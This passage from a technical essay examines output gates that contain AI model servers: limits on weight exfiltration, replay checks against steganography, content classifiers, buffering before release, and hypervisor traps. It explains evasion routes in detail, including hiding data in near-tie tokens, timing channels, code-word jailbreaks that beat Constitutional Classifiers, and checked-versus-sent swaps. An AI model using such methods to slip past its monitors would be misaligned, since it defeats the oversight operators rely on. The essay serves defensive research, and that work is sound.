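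The essay suggests putting the servers in a thick-walled room with one entrance and splitting the optical cable so that several independent devices count the traffic. The cable should also be too slow to carry the weights out quickly, in case the counters fail. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes a similar physical limit on the bandwidth of the enclosure that holds the weights. This limit works even if nobody notices the theft. The standard adds that an organisation needs other controls if its model is not much larger than the output it has to send.

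That condition may be hard to meet. Redwood Research expected a company's best model to generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, and possibly far fewer, because a company with more demand would do better to train a better model. It warned that cheaper, heavily used models would exceed this estimate. Agents that work for hours may have made the estimate too low for the best models too.

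*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-terabyte model whose servers send out about a terabyte of text a day. An intruder who could use all that traffic could copy out the weights in a day, so the operator has to shrink the output before limiting it. Redwood Research proposes keeping a copy of a weaker model on each side of the gate. Arithmetic coding then uses few bits for tokens that the weaker model predicts as likely and more bits for unlikely ones. The copy outside the gate reverses the process to restore the text.

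*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such compression can go. When the large model first rewrote its answer more briefly, the compressed text was about 3% of the original size. The terabyte of daily text would then shrink to 30 gigabytes, and stealing the weights would take 33 days. But thieves can compress the weights too. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika) reports shrinking them by up to 16 times with little loss of quality, which would cut the 33 days to about two.

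The 2026 paper also tested sending only ten bits through the gate. A small model outside the gate drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model can reproduce the questions by running the same small model, so only its ten one-bit answers have to cross. On several sets of easier problems, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of those that only larger models had solved before, so ten bits can't yet replace a full answer. Most of this improvement seems to come from the questioning itself. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model solved 23.3% of such problems with the large model's answers and 19.1% with its own. In the harder AIME competition set, it solved 6.9% with the large model's answers and 10.8% with its own.

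A Redwood Research author estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft of model weights over the network, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence. The limits would not stop an intruder from using the model inside the data centre. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also recommends limiting transfers between internal components. Neither kind of limit does much to protect small secrets such as passwords or to block a single dangerous answer.

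### Recomputing the output

A thief can hide data inside ordinary answers, a technique called *steganography*. If "big" and "large" fit a sentence equally well, a compromised server could use "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1 without the reader noticing.

The defence uses the fact that a computer's random choices are repeatable. To choose a token, many serving programs add a random-looking number $g_i$ to each token's score $z_i$ and take the token with the highest total:

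$$t = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. The numbers $g_i$ come from a starting value, the *seed*, so the same seed and scores always give the same token. A trusted second server with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which token the first server should have chosen at each position. It can process the whole answer at once, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it token by token, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

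The two servers sometimes produce different results even when both run the model correctly. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which varies with how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts. A replay avoids most of this drift because the second server follows the text that the first one sent. More than 98% of tokens then match, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

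An intruder who wants to stay hidden can use only these near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues turned this into a limit on theft. If the verifier would accept any of $n$ tokens at some position, that position can carry at most $\log_2 n$ bits. They tested four models, with answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts. For the largest, with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the output's capacity remained available for hidden data. A theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200. (The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%.)

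This limit assumes that the verification server is trustworthy, that nobody can alter the logs, that the intruder cannot predict which answers the server will check, and that no data leaves by other means, such as the timing of messages. The server checks only where a text came from. If the model itself generates instructions for a weapon, or reveals its own weights in its normal answers, the replay matches and the output passes.

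*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) studied how to turn these comparisons into an alarm. On the four models tested, 41% to 87% of honest responses contained at least one mismatch, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of exfiltration. The 2025 paper sorted tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, but gave no method for combining the evidence over time. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised an alarm at the first dangerous token, nearly every stream of honest responses triggered it. The alarm also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, because the tokens carrying the hidden data were classed only as suspicious.

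Their replacement gathers evidence across many responses. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each response by

$$E = 1 + \lambda\,(A - q)$$

where $A$ is 1 if the response contains a mismatch of a given severity and 0 if it does not. A cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one gives $q$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the score reacts. With $q = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, for example, a suspicious response multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other response halves it. On honest traffic the score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing as much again for errors in estimating $q$ gives a total of 1%, however long the monitor runs. The full method averages seven such scores for mismatches of different severity.

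The monitor caught every simulated stream from an intruder without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knew the seed could keep to the near-ties and was much harder to catch. On one model, the monitor caught every stream that leaked 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 responses. On another, it caught none of the streams that leaked 0.030 bits per token, even after all 250 responses in the test.

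At 0.03 bits per token, a thief who used the full terabyte of daily text (about four bytes per token) would need nearly three years to steal a one-terabyte model, or about two months if the weights were compressed to a sixteenth of their size. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. The guarantee against false alarms also holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software stay as they were during calibration, so operators would have to recalibrate after each change.

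Checking a random sample reveals a theft in progress only after answers have left the server. To use the replay as a gate, an operator would have to check every answer before releasing it. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option, with the server generating a new answer whenever a check fails. Given the speed advantage, replaying an answer might take a fifth to a third as much computing time as generating it, plus the time to process the prompt again. The hardware gate would only enforce the result of the check, so the trusted computing base would also have to include a whole second serving system.

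Baker and colleagues propose that a small cluster that both rival states trust repeat some of the work each state says its chips have done. They expect that governments could get around both on-chip and attached monitoring until engineers solve a long list of open problems.

### Proofs attached to an output

A *zero-knowledge proof* could remove the operator's need for a second copy of the model. The server provides a mathematical proof that it carried out a computation correctly, and the verifier can check the proof without repeating the work or learning the weights. Producing the proof takes far too long for a chatbot. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For another system, they repeat an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove, after about 23 days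 of preparation. Like a replay, such a proof shows only which model produced the text.

Other proofs concern what the output will do. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, George Necula (1997) proposed that the supplier of a program attach a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, such as never accessing memory outside its own area. The recipient needs only a small proof checker and does not have to trust the supplier or the tools that produced the proof. This would suit a gate well because a model could do the harder work of finding the proof, and the gate would only have to check it.

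Somebody still has to write the rule in a formal language. Engineers know how to do this for memory access and for many other properties of short programs. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful email, so nobody can prove that an email is harmless.

### Classifiers that judge content

For most text, the only available check is another model trained to recognise harmful content. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its own models of this kind. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a written list of what to allow and forbid. They mainly guard against *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

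*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version that used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Testers later got past the answer classifier by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless without the prompt.

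Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. The process has two stages:

1. A *linear probe* computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it generates each token. The model has already produced these numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. Averaging over neighbouring tokens keeps one odd word from triggering it.
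2. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate small language model reads the exchange. The system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, and decides whether to block.

In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the small model, and the system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%. The system needed 3.5% of the computing power of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. If those classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by about as much as the first version did, the new system increases it by a little under 1%.

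Detection rates are harder to measure because they depend on the attacker. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe alone reduced the attackers' success rate to about 1.4%, at a setting that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Adding a small classifier reduced the success rate further. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, though, so Anthropic also paid people to attack the complete system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

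This is encouraging but weak evidence of progress over the older classifiers, in which testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and if the attempts were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme completely broke an intermediate version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

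These results do not apply to every kind of output. A classifier trained on questions about weapons has not been trained to recognize commands that wipe databases, and an agent's commands may look harmless individually but cause harm together.

The probe is also hard to use in a hardware gate. It needs numbers from inside the accelerator, which never reach a gate on a network card, and an intruder who controls the serving software could replace them with harmless ones. A gate could use the separate language model instead, but that takes more compute. If the operator already replays answers on a trusted server, that server recomputes the same internal numbers and could run the probe on them with almost no extra compute.

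### A billion responses a day

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when dangerous output is rare. Suppose a service sends a billion responses a day, of which one in a million is dangerous. The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Responses a day | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Stopped | 950 | about 1,000,000 |
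| Let through | 50 | about 999,000,000 |

About one stop in 1,050 is correct (950 of roughly 1,001,000). Lowering the false-alarm rate to Anthropic's 0.05% would still leave half a million false stops a day. Half of all stops would be correct if the classifier wrongly flagged only about one harmless response in a million.

A false stop does little harm if the gate only withholds one answer, because the user can rephrase the question. If each hit shut down a machine, each machine in a 10,000-machine service would shut down about 100 times a day, or once every 14 minutes. Human review before each shutdown would also be impractical, because reviewing a million cases a day at one minute each would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days.

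An automatic shutdown therefore needs stronger evidence than a single classifier hit. A forged signature or traffic to a forbidden address might be enough, since those checks are exact. A score that builds up over many responses might also be enough. If each of the 10,000 machines had its own monitor like that of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, and calibration stayed valid throughout, the expected number of machines ever stopped by mistake would be at most 100.

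The 50 misses may be worse than they look because they are unlikely to be a random sample. An attacker who finds a wording that gets through can reuse it and share it.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Better classifiers would reduce these errors, but there are rules that no gate can enforce just by monitoring output and stopping it. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Fred Schneider (2000) proved that a monitor that follows a program step by step, and can only halt it, can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules for which every violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can undo it.

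"Never send data to an address that is not on the list" is a safety property. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not, because an answer could still come however long the customer has waited. "The output must not depend on the secret key" is not a safety property either, because one run of the program cannot show whether it broke the rule. That depends on what the program would have sent if the key had been different. This is why hidden data is so hard to find by reading a response. The replay avoids this problem by computing what an honest server would have sent.

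*Edit Automata* (Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, 2005) describes a monitor that can suppress or insert steps as well as halt the agent. Suppose an agent may transfer money only if it also files a record of the transfer, which it normally does afterwards. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either allow the transfer, at the risk that no record follows, or stop an agent that may be behaving correctly. An *edit automaton* withholds the transfer until the agent files the record, then releases both.

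A gate that holds output back works the same way. Guillotine, the design by Mickens and colleagues, could also remove or change part of a response. But withholding a step works only if the program can continue without the result. If the agent needs the bank's confirmation number to write the record, and the gate holds the transfer until it has the record, neither can proceed.

### Is containment impossible?

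*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that the problem is more fundamental, because no program can decide in general whether another program will cause harm. The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish.

A perfect harm checker cannot exist, because it would solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. For any program $P$, we can write a new program that runs $P$ and then, if $P$ finishes, does something harmful. If $P$ itself is harmless, the new program causes harm exactly when $P$ finishes, so checking the new program for harm would reveal whether $P$ finishes.

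The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every program. A gate can instead block any output it cannot classify. A gate that blocks everything, for example, lets no harmful output through and is trivial to build. The theorem implies that a gate which never passes a harmful program must sometimes block a harmless one. It does not determine how much useful output would be lost in practice, which is an engineering question.

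Computers already run checks of this kind. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its core. Before running one, it tries to verify that the program will finish and will access only permitted memory. If it can't, it rejects the program, even if the program is harmless. Programmers accept this and rewrite their code until it passes. A gate could treat model-written code the same way, or let the code run only for a fixed time in an isolated environment.

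Refusing doubtful cases works for eBPF because the rules are precise and the checker can detect when it has failed to prove that a program obeys them. A classifier lacks this safeguard, so it may give a well-disguised harmful answer the same low harm score as a harmless one, and the gate then lets the answer through.

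## Holding output back until the check has passed

A check takes time, from microseconds for a signature to a fraction of a second or more for a classifier, and the model keeps producing tokens in the meantime. Until the check passes, the gate has to store the output where no person or program outside can receive it. It can't send the output first and check it afterwards, because nobody can reliably take back an email, a bank transfer or a sentence that someone has already read.

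### The output commit problem

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers met the same constraint decades ago. Such a computer regularly saves a copy of its state, called a *checkpoint*, and restarts from the latest one after a crash. Restarting restores the computer's earlier state but doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues) gives the examples of a printer, which cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the money it has paid out. If the bank's computer crashes just after a withdrawal and restarts from a checkpoint saved just before the withdrawal, the customer has the cash and the bank has no record of it.

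Before it sends any output, the system must therefore make sure that it could recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Specialists call this the *output commit problem*. Elnozahy and colleagues measure a solution's overhead by how long it delays the output and how much the extra work slows the system.

An output gate can hold output in the same way, releasing it after approval rather than after a copy is saved. Checkpoints nearly always succeed, so the held output is nearly always released. The main difference is that a gate has to block some output, and by the time it does, the model has usually generated more text that builds on it.

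### Two systems that solved it by buffering

Cully, Lefebvre and colleagues, in *Remus* (2008), describe a system that keeps a spare copy of a running computer on a second machine. The protected software runs in a virtual machine, and Remus repeats this cycle up to 40 times a second:

1. It pauses the virtual machine for a moment, copies the memory that has changed since the last cycle, and lets the machine continue.
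2. It sends the copy to the backup machine.
3. The backup confirms that it has received everything.
4. Remus releases the network packets that the virtual machine produced before the pause.

Packets generated after the pause wait behind a marker in the queue until the next confirmation. If the main machine crashes, the waiting packets are lost, and the backup takes over within about a second. To anyone outside, this looks like ordinary packet loss, which network software already corrects by resending the data.

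Cully and colleagues measured the slowdown on servers with a single Pentium 4 processor, so their figures are dated. Compiling the Linux kernel took 31% longer with 10 checkpoints a second, 52% longer with 20 and 103% longer with 40. Compiling happens mostly inside the machine, so the overhead came from copying memory, which a token gate does not need to do. In a web-server test, which is closer to a gate's situation, the protected server reached only a little over a quarter of its normal score, mainly because its replies had to wait for the backup. The test changed memory so fast that sending one checkpoint sometimes took more than 100 milliseconds. Remus was still practical enough for wider use, and the Xen virtualisation software has supported it since version 4.0.0, according to the Xen wiki.

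However, if the backup in Remus stops responding, the main machine treats it as crashed, turns the protection off and carries on. Failing open like this suits a system meant to keep a service running, but a gate should not do it.

Two years earlier, *Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) had used buffering to speed up writing to disk. A program that saves a file safely normally has to stop until the disk has stored the data. Most systems let the program continue at once, so a power cut can destroy data the user believes is safe. Nightingale and colleagues also let the program continue, but their system withholds the program's output to the screen or the network until the disk has stored the data that the output depends on. They call this *external synchrony*, because an outside observer cannot distinguish it from a system that waits at every step.

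External synchrony slowed programs much less than Remus did. In a test with heavy disk use, it came within 7% of the speed of the unsafe method, while the fully safe conventional method was more than a hundred times slower. In a web-server test, its throughput was within 8% of the unsafe method's, and each request took at most 33 milliseconds longer on average. The two systems' web tests are not directly comparable, but the difference is consistent with how long each system has to wait. External synchrony waits only for a small write to one disk, whereas Remus has to copy a machine's changed memory to another computer.

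Part of the saving came from grouping disk writes. While nobody is waiting for output, the system collects changes for up to five seconds and writes them together. When a program tries to send something, the system writes at once. A gate could similarly save work by leaving a model's private working notes unchecked until the model produces something that will leave the machine.

External synchrony also shows how a gate can handle output that passes through other programs. If program A has unsaved data and sends a message to program B, the system also withholds B's output until A's data is on the disk. If two programs share memory, the system cannot observe each exchange, so it assumes that each has read everything the other could have written. When a program makes a request whose effects the system cannot trace, the program has to wait. A gate that lets unchecked text reach other programs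 on the host would have to track it in the same way, because any of them might pass it on. It is simpler to put the gate directly after the model, so that no unchecked output reaches another program.

### Releasing a model's output

Applied to tokens, the procedure has six steps:

1. The serving software writes the model's output to a holding buffer that the network card cannot read. (Memory protection can enforce this.)
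2. The gate copies the output into its own memory, where the host cannot change it.
3. The checker examines this copy and reaches a verdict.
4. If the output passes, the checker signs a statement containing the output's *hash*, a short number computed from the text that in practice changes whenever any byte changes. The statement also names the destination and has a serial number.
5. The part of the gate that sends the output computes the hash again from the bytes it is about to send. It sends them only if the hash and destination match and nobody has used the serial number before.
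6. The gate logs the hash, the verdict, the destination and the time.

The hash is most useful when the checker and the sender are separate devices, such as a trusted server that runs a classifier and a network card that sends the packets. A single device that checks and sends the same private copy doesn't need the hash. The destination matters because a salary list may be fine to send to the payroll office but not to a stranger. The serial number prevents an intruder from reusing the approval for a bank transfer to repeat the transfer.

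A crash between sending and logging would leave no record that the output had left. The gate can avoid this by writing the log entry before it sends and adding a confirmation afterwards. After a crash, an entry without a confirmation means the output may or may not have been sent. The gate could resend a chat answer, but somebody should check with the bank before it resends a bank transfer.

If the check fails, the gate deletes the output. The serving software can then discard every token after the last approved one, including those the model generated during the check, and either end the answer or generate a new continuation. This is easier than restoring a whole computer. The software should limit the number of attempts, because an intruder could keep trying different wordings until one passed.

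### Checking one copy and sending another

Steps 2 and 5 guard against an error programmers call *time of check to time of use*. Suppose the gate checks the text in ordinary host memory and then tells the network card to send whatever is at that address. An intruder who controls the host can write a harmless sentence there, wait for approval, and replace the sentence with a stolen password before the card fetches it, so the card sends text the gate never checked.

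Remus happens to avoid this by copying waiting packets out of the memory it shares with the virtual machine before it queues them, so the virtual machine cannot change them later. Cully and colleagues made Remus copy the packets because only a few pages of memory could be shared at once, and packets that waited in them soon blocked the connection.

The gate has to encrypt the answer itself. If the host encrypted it after the check, nobody could compare the result with the approved text, which would reintroduce the error.

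Two programs can also read the same bytes differently. Tool calls often use JSON, a text format that lists names and values, and a message may contain the same name twice, by mistake or on purpose. Some programs then use the first value and others use the last. A checker that uses the first might approve deleting "temp", while the harness uses the last and deletes "customers". The gate can prevent this by rejecting ambiguous messages, or by interpreting the call once and passing only its own rewritten version to the harness.

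### Whole answers, chunks and streams

Chatbot users are used to seeing text appear as the model writes it. A gate that holds the whole answer prevents this, while a gate that lets the text stream can react only after releasing part of it. As a compromise, the gate can collect a fixed number of tokens, check them and release them together. *What breaks when streaming assistants rely on output guardrails alone?*, security advice from the trade site NHIMG, recommends either this kind of buffering or a separate non-streaming route for sensitive requests.

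If the model generates $r$ tokens a second, the gate releases chunks of $k$ tokens and each check takes $c$ seconds, the first text appears after

$$\frac{k}{r} + c$$

seconds. With 50 tokens a second, chunks of 50 tokens and checks of 0.2 seconds, that is 1.2 seconds. Holding a 1,000-token answer until it is complete takes 20.2 seconds. The table compares the options for such an answer. The last column assumes that the answer only becomes recognisably harmful at token 700, and that the checker then recognises it.

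| Method | First text appears | Last text appears | Tokens already sent when the gate stops the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 20.2 s | 20.2 s | 0 |
| Chunks of 200 tokens | 4.2 s | 20.2 s | 600 |
| Chunks of 50 tokens | 1.2 s | 20.2 s | 650 |
| Stream at once, withdraw later | 0.02 s | 20 s | about 710 |

When the output is checked in chunks, the whole answer arrives only 0.2 seconds later than it would without a gate, because the model writes the next chunk while the checker examines the previous one. After the first 1.2 seconds, a reader would hardly notice the gate, since 50 tokens a second is several times faster than most people read.

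Chunks can be too small. If the checker handles one chunk of a conversation at a time, it has to finish each check by the time the next chunk is ready to keep up, so $k$ should be at least $r \times c$, or 10 tokens in this example. With chunks of 5 tokens, the first text would appear after 0.3 seconds, but the 200 checks would take 40 seconds and the answer would arrive at half the normal speed.

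Smaller chunks also require more checks. A server that generates 20,000 tokens a second would need 400 checks a second for chunks of 50 tokens, with about 80 in progress at any moment. If the checker started from the beginning of the answer for each check, it would read 10,500 tokens in total to check a 1,000-token answer. It can avoid most of this rereading by storing its intermediate results, as language models normally do when generating text.

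The main drawback of holding output is the delay, since the memory needed is small. At four bytes per token, a 1,000-token answer takes up 4 kilobytes, so the server in this example, which writes 400 answers at once, would need 1.6 megabytes to hold them all.

The buffer can also make it harder for an intruder to hide data in the timing of messages, for example by sending a packet slightly early for a 1 and slightly late for a 0. Replaying the answers on a second server does not detect this signal, but a gate that releases chunks of equal size at regular intervals removes most of it.

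Withdrawing text after it has appeared is much weaker than holding it back. A chat program can delete a paragraph from the screen, but the user may have already read or copied it, and a modified program can ignore the request to delete. NHIMG similarly notes that cutting off the rest of a stream is not enough once the first tokens are visible. Withdrawal may be acceptable for rude language, where a second's exposure does little damage, but it is useless for a password.

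### Harm that spreads over several chunks

Chunks of 50 tokens hardly improve on streaming by the measure in the table's last column, with 650 tokens sent instead of 710. Chunks work well when the harmful part is short. If the model reveals a password between tokens 690 and 700, the gate can stop the chunk that contains it, whereas streaming would already have sent it. But when the harm builds up gradually, as in a set of instructions whose purpose only becomes clear near the end, chunks work badly because the gate has already sent most of the instructions by then.

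The checker can reduce the problem by reading each chunk together with the prompt and all earlier output, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do, so that it can recognise a pattern that crosses a boundary. Suppose a secret key of 40 random letters and digits is split evenly across two chunks. The first half may pass as a meaningless string, but the checker can recognise the complete key and stop the second half. An attacker would then have to guess the remaining 20 characters from $62^{20}$, or about $7\times10^{35}$, possibilities. Stopping the last chunk can help less with a recipe, because someone who has seven of its eight steps may be able to work out the last one.

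An operator can therefore hold the whole answer only when a request looks risky, and release other answers in chunks. This spares most users the long delay, but whatever sorts the requests now makes part of the decision. An attacker will try to make a dangerous request look routine, and an intruder who controls the sorting software can label every request routine. The gate has to do the sorting itself or repeat it.

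### Holding tool calls

Tool calls are the easiest output to hold in full. A harness can't normally execute half a command, so it has to wait for the last token anyway. At 50 tokens a second, a 60-token call takes 1.2 seconds to generate, and a gate that then takes 0.2 seconds to check it adds only that 0.2 seconds. An agent that makes 200 calls one after another would lose 40 seconds, which matters little if the job takes an hour.

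A partial command can also be misleading. "Delete /home/anna/cache" begins with "delete /home/anna", so a checker that had to decide halfway through would be judging a different command from the one the harness runs.

A bad tool call also usually has more serious consequences than a bad answer, because a person can decide not to act on an answer, whereas a harness normally executes a call right away. If an operator can hold only one kind of output in full, tool calls are the better choice.

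A harmful action can still be split across several calls. An agent might write a script called "cleanup" in one call and run it an hour later in another. The second call contains only the script's name, so the checker also needs the file's contents. It can read the file when the agent asks to run it, if nothing can change the file between the check and the run. Or it can keep a record of which files the agent has written, much as external synchrony records which programs depend on unsaved data. Neither works well if the agent downloads the script from a website that the gate does not control.

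### The execution-finality proposals of 2026

Two proposals from 2026 apply the same principle to AI and call it *execution finality*. In both, the model's output is only a candidate until a final gate accepts it. Neither is a standard or an official position.

*Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* is a post on Futurium, a discussion forum hosted on the European Commission's website. It was online by 23 April 2026 and responds to Anthropic's decision to offer its model Claude Mythos Preview only to invited organisations. It proposes separating a "compute plane", which runs the model and can be anywhere, from an "authority plane", which holds the keys for releasing output and stays under local control. The EU could then use foreign data centres and still keep what the post calls "Veto Power" over every token.

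The veto would depend on hardware at the foreign end. The post allows the model to run on machines that are not fully trusted. Whoever controls those machines already has the tokens in readable form and can send them out by another route, even if the keys in Europe stop the gate from approving the output.

The post also objects that ordinary output filters act too late, because they examine dangerous text only after the model has produced it. The gate it proposes must also wait for the text. This is not a serious weakness in either case, since text in a sealed buffer harms nobody, but it means that the gate's advantage over ordinary filters is its location rather than its timing.

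The gate would release an output only after verifying a temporary identity for the session, a token stating the permitted purpose and place, and a "fingerprint" of the logic the model followed. The fingerprint is the least convincing part, because a language model performs largely the same multiplications whether it writes a poem or a computer virus. The post does not explain what else the fingerprint would measure, and it reports no implementation or test results.

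*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) gives a more careful account. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sangam Das, an independent inventor in India, submitted it as an individual. According to the draft, publication does not mean the IETF has adopted or approved anything in it. The version of 6 September 2026 expires on 10 March 2027. Das also filed a patent disclosure on the draft on 31 August (IETF, 2026).

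Das is mainly concerned with people copying a model, and much less with harmful text. The draft covers information that could help them and that ordinary users do not normally receive, such as the model's full list of token probabilities. Ordinary answers may bypass the gate. In Das's example, a business partner is allowed 100 detailed probability reports. The model computes report 101 as usual, but the gate does not release it. The gate must also refuse if the partner reuses the approval for report 100 or restores an old copy of the server with the counter at 20. If two requests arrive when only one report remains, at most one may succeed.

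The draft allows the gate to release a long answer in chunks under a single approval with a fixed limit. This saves time, but if the operator cancels the approval halfway, the gate may keep sending until it next checks whether the approval is still valid. Das leaves each operator to set and test a maximum delay. *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026), a companion draft, applies the idea to tool calls. In it, Das argues that existing safeguards act around the moment when the host executes a call but don't control the execution itself.

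Das has implemented the design in *Beyond Attestation* only as a software demonstration, a Python program with a small database, written with help from ChatGPT. The program ties each approval to a hash of the output and marks the approval as used before returning the output, so a crash between those two steps can lose an answer but cannot release it twice. It passed all 14 of its tests, including checks that it blocks changes to the text or the destination after approval.

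The tests ran on a virtual machine without a GPU, a DPU or protected hardware. Das states that the program cannot prevent data from leaving by other routes, and that nobody has independently audited it or measured its overhead on a real model server.

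## What processor traps can and cannot do

A holding buffer is useless if the network card or other software can read it before its contents pass the check. Processors can block access to the buffer and raise a trap, which hands control to privileged software, whenever a program tries to use it. This works very well on a CPU. On an accelerator, the privileged software is notified late, and other work may continue in the meantime.

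### How a CPU stops an instruction

The CPU translates each address a program uses into a physical memory location by looking it up in a *page table*, which the operating system maintains. The table divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KB, about enough for a 1,000-token answer. Each entry gives one page's physical location and contains a few permission bits, which specify, for example, whether the program may write to the page and whether only privileged code may use it.

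Suppose a program tries to write to a page that it may only read:

1. The CPU looks up the page's entry before it carries out the write.
2. The entry forbids writing, so the CPU abandons the instruction and the memory stays as it was.
3. The CPU records which instruction failed, which address it tried to reach and what kind of access it attempted.
4. It switches to privileged mode and jumps to a handler that the operating system registered at start-up.
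5. The handler can end the program, perform the action on its behalf, or change the entry and let the CPU try the instruction again.

The program can't skip the check, because the processor's circuits perform it on every access. Certain instructions, such as the one that halts the processor, also cause a trap whenever an unprivileged program tries to run them.

CPU traps of this kind are *precise*, meaning that every earlier instruction has finished and no later one has taken effect. The Meltdown attack, published in 2018, exploited an exception to this. To save time, a modern CPU starts later instructions early and discards their results if a trap occurs. On the affected chips, the discarded instructions could use the forbidden data and leave traces in the cache that let the program work out the data. Operating systems responded by removing most of their own memory from programs' page tables.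 A gate should likewise leave its buffer's page out of the page table entirely. Writes do not have this weakness, because the CPU sends a write to memory or to a device only once the instruction is certain to complete.

### Guarding the output page and the start register

To send a packet, the operating system's driver writes the packet's address into a list in memory. It then writes to a *start register* on the network card (engineers often call it a doorbell), and the card fetches the packet by DMA. The CPU reaches this register through a memory address, so page tables can block access to it as they can for ordinary memory.

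The operating system's own page tables are no help if an intruder controls the operating system. Server CPUs have a second set of tables that only a hypervisor can change, and an access goes ahead only if both sets allow it. A gate can use the second set as follows:

1. The hypervisor leaves the start register's page out of its table.
2. The driver prepares a packet and writes to the start register, which causes a trap.
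3. The hypervisor copies the packet into private memory and gives the copy to the checker. The driver can carry on with other work.
4. If the packet passes, the hypervisor gives the network card the address of the private copy and writes to the start register itself.
5. If the packet fails, the hypervisor deletes the copy, and the card never fetches it.

Opening the page after a pass and letting the driver try again would be simpler but unsafe, because software on another core could use the register while the page was open. Closing the page also takes time, because each core keeps its own cache of recent translations and can still reach the page until the hypervisor makes it discard the old entry.

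The output page needs different protection. The model's software has to write to it, and a trap on each write would happen before the text is there. The page should instead be left out of the tables of every program that could send it, and out of the network card's table. By the time the driver writes to the start register, the whole packet is in memory and the checker can read it.

Trapping into a hypervisor and returning takes roughly a microsecond on a modern server. If the server releases 400 chunks a second, the traps take about 0.4 milliseconds of one core's time each second, far less than the checker uses.

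Guillotine does not need this technique, because its model cores cannot reach the devices and must send requests through its interrupt-based ports. Exceptions such as division by zero go to the model's own software, without involving the hypervisor. Guillotine does use processor traps in two places. A hypervisor core can set *watchpoints*, which trigger when a model core uses a chosen piece of code or memory. And if the hypervisor's own processor reports an unexpected hardware error, the hypervisor restarts with the model cut off from the outside. This fails closed, but a faulty memory chip could cause an outage.

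### Turning a verdict into a permission

The CPU decides whether to trap by comparing the address, the kind of access and the program's privileges with bits in a page table. It does not check the bytes being written, so it cannot distinguish a program storing "delete temp" from one storing "delete customers" with the same instructions. A page table cannot even enforce a list of permitted destinations, because a packet's destination is part of its data.

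A gate could trap every instruction and have the handler examine the data each time, but a trap takes thousands of times longer than an ordinary instruction. The handler would also have the same difficulty as any other checker in judging what a text means.

The checker therefore has to produce its result first, by whatever method the builder has chosen. A small piece of privileged software then turns a pass into something the hardware can enforce, such as a permission bit, a new table entry, or a write to the start register. The hardware enforces the result even if the checker was wrong.

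### Faults on an accelerator

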